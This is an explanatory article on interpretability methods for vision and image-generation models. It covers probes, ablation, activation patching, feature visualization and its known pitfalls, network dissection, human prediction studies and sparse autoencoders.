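# What Interpretability Methods Reveal Inside Vision and Image-Generation Models

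## What is inside a vision model, and how can it be examined?

A vision model is a neural network that takes in or produces images. Engineers choose its architecture and training data, but an automatic optimisation process sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand the trained network by studying its internal computations and relating them to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an early example from 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus inspected the image classifier AlexNet and found edge detectors in its early layers and responses to more complex patterns in its deeper ones.

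Vision models are neural networks that compute in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting list for a given picture is the layer's *activation*, and each number in it is a *unit*, also called a neuron or channel. Vision models usually compute a separate list for every position in the picture, so an activation often corresponds to one small patch rather than the whole image. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Most methods in this field begin by recording activations.

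### Models that recognise images

A convolutional classifier slides a small grid of weights across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a unit that detects a curve in the top left corner also detects it in the bottom right. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that set the state of the art in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs. It is long obsolete as a classifier, but it still matters because Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put thousands of hours into studying its individual units. The connections between these units are comparatively easy to read. Where a layer uses a 5 × 5 convolution, a 5 × 5 grid of weights links an earlier unit to a later one. When the earlier unit fires at a given position, it excites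 the later unit if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

Vision transformers (ViTs) process an image as a sequence of patches instead of using this sliding grid. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) fed these patches to a transformer, the architecture behind language models, in place of words. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) describes a common version, ViT-B/16, which cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each patch into a *token* (a list of 768 numbers), and sends the tokens through 12 blocks. An extra token, CLS, belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. The classifier uses this token to classify the image.

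Each block has two parts. In the attention part, the network computes a query, a key and a value from every token. The weight that token *t* gives to token *s* is softmax(*q<sub>t</sub>* · *k<sub>s</sub>* / √*d*), where *d* is the length of the query and the softmax scales the weights so that they add up to one. Token *t* then receives the weighted sum of the values, which moves information between patches. The other part, a small network called an MLP, transforms each token separately. Both parts add their result to the token's list instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It makes transformers convenient to study because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the activation at any depth is the input plus the sum of everything earlier components added.

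CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captions rather than the category labels used to train ImageNet classifiers. One network turns a picture into a vector, another turns a text into a vector, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart. The output is a similarity score for a picture and a text, which makes it harder to explain. According to *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), the usual maps of which pixels matter in a single input can mislead under this training objective.

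DINOv2 is trained without labels or captions, so any concepts found inside it did not come from captions. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a ViT with one billion parameters on curated images, using agreement between different views of the same picture as the training signal. They then trained smaller models to imitate it, and these beat OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on most of the benchmarks tested.

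### Models that generate images

Most image generators of recent years are latent diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by repeated denoising. They work on a compressed version of the image. An encoder squeezes the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the *latent* *z*<sub>0</sub>, and a decoder turns a finished latent back into pixels. For training, the engineers take a clean latent, scale it down and add noise:

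*z<sub>t</sub>* = α<sub>*t*</sub> *z*<sub>0</sub> + σ<sub>*t*</sub> ε

Here ε is random Gaussian noise, and *t* sets the noise level. As *t* rises, α<sub>*t*</sub> shrinks towards zero and the noise dominates. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) writes the denoising network as ε<sub>θ</sub>(*z<sub>t</sub>*, *t*, *c*). The network predicts the noise from the noisy latent, the noise level and the conditioning information *c*, which for these models is the encoded prompt.

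An accurate prediction of the noise also gives an accurate estimate of the picture, because the clean latent can be estimated as (*z<sub>t</sub>* − σ<sub>*t*</sub> ε<sub>θ</sub>) / α<sub>*t*</sub>. Suppose one entry of the latent is 2, the noise there is −1, and both coefficients are 0.5. The network receives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. If it correctly predicts −1, the estimate is (0.5 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 2, the original value. At high noise levels the prediction is poor, so the sampler moves only part of the way towards the estimate, runs the network again and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator that Yamamoto and colleagues examined, takes 28 such steps in their set-up and passes through 24 transformer blocks in each. Unlike a classifier, a generator can therefore be studied by when something happens during sampling as well as where in the network it happens.

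A text encoder converts the prompt into a second set of tokens, each a vector, which the denoising network uses through attention. During training, captions help the network predict the noise, because it can clean up a smudge more easily if it also has the words "an apple". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, contrast the generators SDXL, SD3 and FLUX, which use CLIP or the text model T5 as encoders, with Qwen-Image, which wraps the prompt in a chat format and runs it through a large vision-language model.

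Early diffusion models used a U-Net as the denoising network. A U-Net is a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the latent to a coarse grid and expands it again, with shortcuts between matching resolutions. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (Feng, 2026) describes the move from U-Nets to the diffusion transformer (DiT), which cuts the noisy latent into patches and treats them as tokens, much as a ViT does. *DiTailed* (2026) describes the next step, the multimodal MM-DiT, which puts image and text tokens in one sequence where they attend to each other.

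Many newer models also predict something other than the noise. In flow matching, a straight line connects the data *z<sub>0</sub>* to the noise ε, *z<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *t*) *z*<sub>0</sub> + *t* ε, and the network predicts the velocity along it, ε − *z*<sub>0</sub>. According to Feng, diffusion and flow matching differ mainly in the choice of path and predicted quantity, which changes how much weight training gives to each noise level. For interpretability, the change from U-Nets to transformers matters more, because findings about the layers of a U-Net do not automatically carry over to a stack of identical transformer blocks.

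### Features, directions and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a curve, a wheel or a cat's face. Some units represent a single feature, but others respond to several unrelated ones and are called *polysemantic*. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Artificial images made to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it is not responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. Polysemantic units make it hard to interpret a network one connection at a time. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

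Researchers usually look at *directions* instead of single units. A direction is a fixed combination of units, for instance 0.8 of the first and 0.6 of the second. To measure how strongly it is present, one multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds up the products. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation *h* is approximately a sum of such directions, *h* ≈ Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* φ<sub>*i*</sub>, where φ<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of feature *i* and *a<sub>i</sub>* is its strength on this input, with most strengths at zero. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation rather than a universal law, because there is good evidence for it for some concepts but counterexamples for others. They also explain why single units are more meaningful in some parts of a model than in others. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each unit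 separately, which gives individual units a special status. The residual stream has no such function, so a feature there may lie along any direction.

One explanation for why a network mixes its features is *superposition*. A layer can store more features than it has units if their directions overlap slightly. For example, two units can store three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 2, the reading along its own direction is 2 and the readings along the other two are −1, which a ReLU cuts to zero. But when two features are active at strength 2 together, each of their readings drops to 1, so the arrangement works only if few features are active at once. Larger layers can store far more features per unit, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions *n*, while only *n* directions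 can be exactly perpendicular.

Olah and colleagues saw what looks like this process in the middle of InceptionV1. One layer contains a dedicated car detector, built from detectors for windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs, which causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture. Whether superposition explains polysemantic units in general is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which units became polysemantic even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own. The superposition view of the activation underlies sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to separate the mixed features, and much of the research on *circuits*, the groups of connected features that carry out a task.

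### Reading an activation and changing it

Researchers can find out what an activation represents in two ways. They can read it, either by collecting the images that activate a unit most strongly or by training a predictor on recorded activations. They can also change it while the model runs and observe the effect on the output. Researchers need to change the activation to show that the model uses the information, because reading it shows only that the information is present.

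The standard tool for reading activations is the *linear probe*, a simple predictor of the form *w* · *h* + *b*, trained on activations with known labels while the model stays frozen. Suppose a layer has two units, a picture of a cat produces the activation (3, 1), and a cat probe with *b* = 0 has learned the direction (0.8, 0.6), which has length one. The reading is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. Subtracting 3.0 times (0.8, 0.6) from the activation removes the direction and leaves (0.6, −0.8). The reading is then 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the probe no longer detects a cat.

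Removing the cat direction may not affect the model's output. If the next layer uses only the activation's component along (0.6, −0.8), that component is 1.0 both before and after the removal, so everything downstream stays the same. Neither the probe's success before the removal nor its failure afterward would show that the model uses the cat direction.

Sanghavi used this procedure to test whether a ViT-B/16 trained only to classify photographs also represents how far away things are. A linear probe on block 8 estimated the depth of each patch in indoor scenes with an average error of 0.875 metres. The same probe on an untrained copy of the network had an error of 1.12 metres, so training had added some depth information. (The untrained copy probably benefits from the tendency of things at the bottom of a room picture to be closer.) Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations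 raised the error to 1.60 metres, while subtracting a random direction left it at 0.874. Sanghavi presents this as a causal analysis but concedes that the deletion removes what the probe reads, and that the experiment never checked whether the network's classifications changed.

Closing that gap requires changing something inside the model and observing its output. *Ablation* removes a unit, a direction or a whole component. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish setting the activation to zero from replacing it with its average over a dataset. *Steering* adds or scales a direction. For example, adding twice the cat direction to (3, 1) gives (4.6, 2.2) and raises the reading from 3 to 5. If the direction matters, the model should behave as though the picture were more cat-like. *The Geometry of Representational Failures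 in Vision Language Models* (2026) steers from one concept to another, in proportion to how strongly the first is present, and counts how often the model then detects the second.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. Cirillo and colleagues tested it on a ViT that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. While the model processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of the first block's MLP with the output recorded for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction flipped. The same swap worked in the second and third blocks but in none of the later ones. Because each swap requires a full run of the model, researchers often use a faster estimate, attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output score. It covers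 all components with two forward runs and one backward run, but it treats the network as locally linear.

An experiment in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows most clearly how much the information present in a model can differ from the information it uses. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a ViT to count up to ten black shapes, each aligned with the patch grid, until it made no mistakes. They then took pairs of pictures, such as one with two shapes and a copy with one of them removed, and moved single tokens between the model's runs on the two pictures. They also used probes to test whether the count could be read from the same kinds of token.

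| Token | Depth | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Shape | Final layers | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle layers | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS | Final layers | Yes | Yes |

The middle-layer result for shapes is odd because the token that Huang and Chang moved belonged to the shape present in *both* pictures, yet the answer shifted from one to two. The token must therefore have carried some information about the total. The null result for shapes at the very end is less surprising, since the classifier reads only CLS and doesn't use the other tokens after the last attention step. The task is artificial, and with three or four shapes the patches often pushed the count in the right direction without reaching the correct number. Still, a researcher using only probes would have picked out the wrong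 tokens in the final layers. The same problem arises in studying brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a finding that the category of a seen object can be decoded across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

Interventions also have weaknesses, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists several. The result can depend on the replacement value (zero, an average or another input's activation) and on whether researchers measure probabilities, raw scores or accuracy. Removing a part also puts the network in a state that didn't occur in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. A patch can even change the behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that plays no role in normal operation. Barez and colleagues point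 out that finding no effect is ambiguous too, because a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network may keep the output steady.

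## What does a single unit in a vision model respond to?

Researchers usually start studying a unit by running a large set of photographs through the model and looking at the ones that activate it most, called the unit's *dataset examples*. A convolutional network applies each unit at every position in the image, so researchers often score a photograph by the unit's average activation over those positions. If the top nine photographs all show dogs' faces, the unit may detect dogs' faces, or it may detect only eyes or fur, which nearly always appear in the same photographs.

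### Making an image that excites a unit

Feature visualization gets around this by building an image from scratch. The standard recipe comes from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*. It begins with random noise and changes the pixels in small steps. In its simplest form, each step is

*x* ← *x* + η ∇*a*(*x*)

where *x* is the image, *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. The gradient ∇*a*(*x*) lists how strongly the activation would react to a small change in each pixel. If it is 2 at some pixel and η is 0.05, that pixel becomes brighter by 0.1. After 2,560 such steps the image contains whatever raised the activation, and nothing that merely tends to appear next to it in photographs.

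Without further constraints, the recipe produces fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but looks like nothing in a real photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail.

One remedy is to suppress fine detail, for instance by blurring the image at every step, but this also weakens real edges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead describe the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves, scale the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and optimize the scaled waves by gradient ascent. Before each step, they also randomly shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. An eye or a curve still activates the unit after these changes, but a noise pattern that depends on one exact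 alignment does not.

These constraints affect the final picture, so it is never purely a product of the unit. The problem is worst when researchers search only among images that a separate generator can produce. The results look like photographs, but it is hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the generator.

A single optimised image can also mislead by showing only one of the things a unit responds to. For one unit in the middle of InceptionV1, the image resembled the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once, adding a term that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. The dataset examples supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

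### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

With both methods, a person has to decide what the images have in common. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a score. They assembled Broden, a dataset that labels scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the picture, marked the area above the threshold and compared it with the area of each labelled concept. The score is the *intersection over union*, the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one.

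Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels in a picture and a lamp covers 150, with 50 pixels in common. The union is 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, so the score is 50/200 = 0.25. If the unit also marks 40 pixels in a second picture that has no lamp, the total intersection stays at 50 but the total union rises to 240, so the score falls to about 0.21.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. If a unit marks 100 pixels and the lamp covers 160, an overlap of 11 pixels is enough. They report that using a different threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. They also had human raters check the labels, using AlexNet units whose meaning people had already agreed on. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. In the first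 layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

Their most useful experiment tested whether single units are easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in that last layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units are therefore much easier to interpret than random directions, at least in this network.

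The labels are weaker evidence. *Network Dissection* can only find concepts that someone has labelled. One unit in InceptionV1 correlated most strongly with cats, although it appears to detect whiskers pointing left. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts matched any unit. It also argues that a match does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept, which would take an ablation to test.

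### Curve detectors

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are probably the most thoroughly studied units in any vision model. They sit in an early layer and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to curves at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues chose them because they lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubted.

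Olah and colleagues offer several independent arguments that these units really detect curves:

- Feature visualization reliably produces curves.
- The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain flatter or slightly misaligned ones.
- Artificial drawings of curves excite the unit only near its own orientation, whatever the background. Straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
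- When a photograph that excites one unit is slowly rotated, that unit's activation fades and the unit for the next orientation takes over.

Three more arguments use the weights connecting the curve detectors to earlier and later units. The arguments are convincing together because they have different weaknesses. For example, many of the photographs that most activate one of these units show clocks, so dataset examples alone might suggest that it detects clocks. The unit also responds to a drawn curve on a plain background, which rules that out.

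A unit's name describes its strong responses better than its weak ones. The best-studied curve detector fires in about 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. A researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. Almost all the patches that strongly activated the unit contained curves, but many that weakly activated it had no obvious curve. Patches with clear or imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of the unit's total activation. Some of the rest may be due to sorting errors, since a closer look revealed faint curves in many of those patches. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments do not rule out a rare second stimulus.

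### From object boundaries to written names

Other units respond to unexpected features. High-low frequency detectors fire when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah and colleagues think these detectors help find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. Deeper in the network, one unit responds to dogs' heads seen from any angle. Its visualization shows an anatomically impossible head, but the dataset examples support this interpretation.

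Researchers make more than one visualization of a unit because a single image can miss some of what it responds to. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several different images for the unit that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, they got cats, foxes and cars. A single label for this unit would be wrong, even if it matched the top image well.

CLIP, the model that learns from captions, contains units that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues call these units multimodal neurons and compare them with a human neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. The best-known CLIP example responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic drawings of Spider-Man and the word "spider".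 Goh and colleagues compare it with a person detector in InceptionV1, which responds to faces but not significantly to drawings of faces.

OpenAI found that most units in the version of CLIP it studied were easy to interpret. It also found that text in an image could mislead the model. One unit responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and adding such text to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The text must have changed the activations of many other units too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error came from this one.

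CLIP can also recognise things for which it seems to have no unit. It could often identify photographs of San Francisco, sometimes even the neighbourhood, yet OpenAI's researchers could not find a San Francisco unit. They suspect the information is encoded in the model's activations as a direction or some more complicated structure.

### Naming units automatically

Nobody can study thousands of units as closely as the curve detectors, so researchers have tried to automate the descriptions. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main approaches. MILAN is a captioning model trained on human descriptions of units, and it writes a description for each unit. CLIP-Dissect doesn't need human descriptions because it uses CLIP to match a unit's top images against a large list of phrases. MAIA uses a language model with tools, which can look at a unit's top images, generate new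 ones or edit existing ones before describing the unit (*Beyond Top Activations*, 2025). *Beyond Top Activations* also describes a method that gives polysemantic units a weighted list of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, instead of a single name.

LINE, the newest of these systems, searches for a unit's name by trial and error. It starts with ten category names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model takes this list with its scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator then draws five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept to summarise the three best, and LINE names the unit after the highest-scoring concept overall. For one unit, the starting label was "pool table", but the search found that "weightlifting" activated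 it more strongly.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the names that LINE and CLIP-Dissect give to units. Their benchmark generates pictures of each named concept and checks whether they activate the unit more than control images do. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. On 100 units of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, LINE scored 0.97 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.87. On a vision transformer, LINE scored 0.94 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.74.

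These scores overstate how close the problem is to being solved. LINE chooses names by how strongly generated pictures excite the unit, and the benchmark measures nearly the same thing. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the correlation between a unit's activation on each image and how well that image matches the unit's name. For LINE, it ranged from about 0.03 to 0.08 across the models, and for the rival methods it was also below 0.1. The correlations may be low partly because most pictures contain nothing that excites a given unit. Still, a name that identifies what most excites a unit appears to predict little about its response to ordinary images.

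### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If people understand a unit, they should be able to predict its response to a new picture. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1 and images that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were feature visualizations and 92% when they were ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster and more confidently with the photographs. Participants who already knew about feature visualization did no better than those who didn't.

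Photographs may have had an advantage here because the new pictures were photographs too. The task also doesn't test the main argument for feature visualization, which is that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and chose the one that would excite the unit more. They were right about 68% of the time with feature visualizations, 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. The examples helped a little, but the visualizations gave no clear advantage over photographs, even though this task should have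 suited them best.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that units in larger models were no easier to understand, even though larger models have more units and could give each feature its own. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models, which ranged from 6.8 to 89 million parameters and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. Accuracy with photographs as examples stayed near 80% for all nine, and no newer model scored higher than InceptionV1.

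Even that 80% depended on an easy task, choosing between two photographs from the very top and bottom of the unit's range. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel took the two from slightly less extreme positions, accuracy with photographs dropped sharply and accuracy with visualizations fell almost to chance. Like the hand-sorted patches for the curve detector, these results show that top examples are a poor guide to how a unit behaves most of the time.

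*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the task. The researchers replaced the most exciting examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about it. Participants should have dropped to chance, 50%, but they still reached 60% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer. They could rule out one of the two photographs because it resembled the images that excite the unit least. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 had scored higher than the transformer, 83% to 80%. Relative to these new baselines, the order reverses, because the transformer's score is 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50's is only 23. The small differences between models in the earlier study are therefore not reliable, although the drop on harder pictures still needs explaining.

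Another possibility is that single units are the wrong thing to test. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced human participants with an automatic measure of how similar a unit's top images are to one another. The measure agreed moderately well with human choices in early layers but poorly in later ones, so the study used only an early layer. In that layer, directions found by grouping similar activations scored higher than single units. Although the rotation experiment found units easier to interpret than random directions, other directions may be easier still.

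Colin and colleagues therefore used directions from sparse autoencoders to compare six vision transformers. Participants saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it in a new image. Their clicks were scored on a scale where chance is 50. An ordinary supervised transformer scored 86. CLIP and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, scored about 80, and DINOv2 scored 71 even though participants were more confident about its features than about any other model's. Features that fire in a small area were the easiest to understand. The scores did not correlate significantly with performance on vision tasks, but six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

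Automatic measures have given less uniform results. According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), common models differ strongly in how interpretable their components are, and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually score lower. Better performance may therefore go with more interpretable components within one family of models, even if it doesn't across families.

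### Making a visualization show the wrong thing

The human experiments assume that a visualization at least depicts the unit correctly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that it need not. They built a "fooling circuit", a few extra units that make a feather detector look like a doughnut detector. It contains a feather unit *F*, a doughnut unit *D* and a small classifier *E*, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for the kind of image that arises during feature visualization. With *k* as a very large number, the circuit computes

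*B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*)

*C* = ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

For a photograph of a feather, with *k* = 100, *F* = 5, *D* = 0 and *E* = 1, *B* = ReLU(−100) = 0 and *C* = ReLU(5) = 5, so *A* = 5, the same as the feather unit's response. During feature visualization, *E* = 0, which makes *C* zero and leaves *A* equal to *D*. Following the gradient of *A* then produces an image of a doughnut, although *A* never responds to doughnuts in photographs.

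Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 and could make the visualizations show any image they chose, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that are inactive on natural photographs and activate only at the extreme activations that visualization produces. In a ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer look almost the same, with no change in accuracy.

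Such tampering requires access to the model, so it mainly matters to someone auditing another party's network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore looked for a similar problem in an unmodified InceptionV1. They made visualizations for its output categories and compared the activations these caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of the same category. In the first two thirds of the layers, activations for a cat visualization were about as different from those for cat photographs as activations for photographs of other categories were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network thus processes visualizations and photographs differently in most layers, even when both lead to the same output. However, the experiment covered only output units, and a curve detector has far fewer layers before it in which the processing could differ.

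Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images that excite a unit most and least guarantee little about its response to other images. Suppose someone knows these two images and their activations, say 10 and 0. Guessing 5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 5. No method of reading the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error, even if one knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, because another unit could have the same two extreme images and respond very differently to the rest. The extremes do not even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to 10 or to 0. Exact prediction is possible only for extremely simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input. These are worst-case results, and they do not show that real units usually behave so erratically.

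Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who defend feature visualization, wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The case for curve detectors also relies on tests with drawn curves and rotated photographs, which measure the unit's response directly and would stand even if every visualization were wrong. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples, although a determined adversary can manipulate those too. This additional evidence is stronger for the curve detectors than for most other units in InceptionV1, because researchers studied the curve family for months and many of its neighbours for only a few minutes.

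## How are units with several meanings separated into clearer features?

If a layer stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers must find those directions before they can tell which features a picture contains. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from recorded activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them.

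### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from a basic version whose encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of strengths *a*, known as the code:

*a* = ReLU(*W*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

The code has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, usually several times as many entries as *h* has units. The ReLU keeps the entries non-negative, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. The decoder multiplies each strength by the direction of its feature and adds up the results:

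*ĥ* = *a*<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

Training adjusts the encoder weights *W*, the offsets *b* and *c*, and the directions φ, while the vision model itself stays frozen. It minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which grows with the total strength of the features and so drives most of them to zero. Without a constraint like this, an SAE with more features than units could copy every activation without separating the units' meanings.

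In the earlier example, two units store three features 120 degrees apart. Suppose the features' directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the encoder projects the activation onto each direction and then applies the ReLU. If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the code is (2, 0, 0). The decoder recovers the activation exactly from this code.

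If the first two features are active at strength 1 each, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The code contains the right features at half their true strength, because each direction points partly against the other. Since the three directions add up to zero, no choice of weights lets a single ReLU layer recover both single features and pairs correctly at every strength. If all three features are active at strength 1, the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a picture with none of them, so no encoder could tell the two apart.

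In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks do learn such arrangements. They trained a tiny network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

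### Ways to keep the code sparse

The L1 penalty also weakens features that are present. In the first case above, the SAE would minimise (2 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which gives *a* = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the strength is 1.8 instead of 2. As Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) explain in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE can also easily evade the penalty by halving all the strengths and doubling the length of all the directions, which halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. One remedy is to fix the length of every direction at one.

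Gao and colleagues instead use *TopK*, which has no penalty. It keeps the *k* largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero, so the researcher directly chooses how many features are active. The drawback is that a patch of plain sky gets as many active features as a patch of crowded street.

Bussmann and colleagues' *BatchTopK* relaxes this by keeping the *n* × *k* largest entries across a batch of *n* activations. Suppose *k* is 2, the entries for a sky patch are 3, 0.2 and 0.1, and those for a street patch are 5, 4 and 2. TopK keeps 3 and 0.2 for the sky and 5 and 4 for the street. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, which gives the sky one feature and the street three. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so the result for one image no longer depends on the others. On two language models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK with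 the same average number of active features.

Many features in a dictionary can end up *dead*, meaning they never activate on any input. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this happens when the encoder's value for a feature is always negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero, or when the value is never among the largest, which TopK keeps. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss provides no training signal to improve it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. They start the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and add a second loss term that trains the dead features closest to activating to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both measures, only 7% of features were dead in a 16-million-feature dictionary for the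 language model GPT-4.

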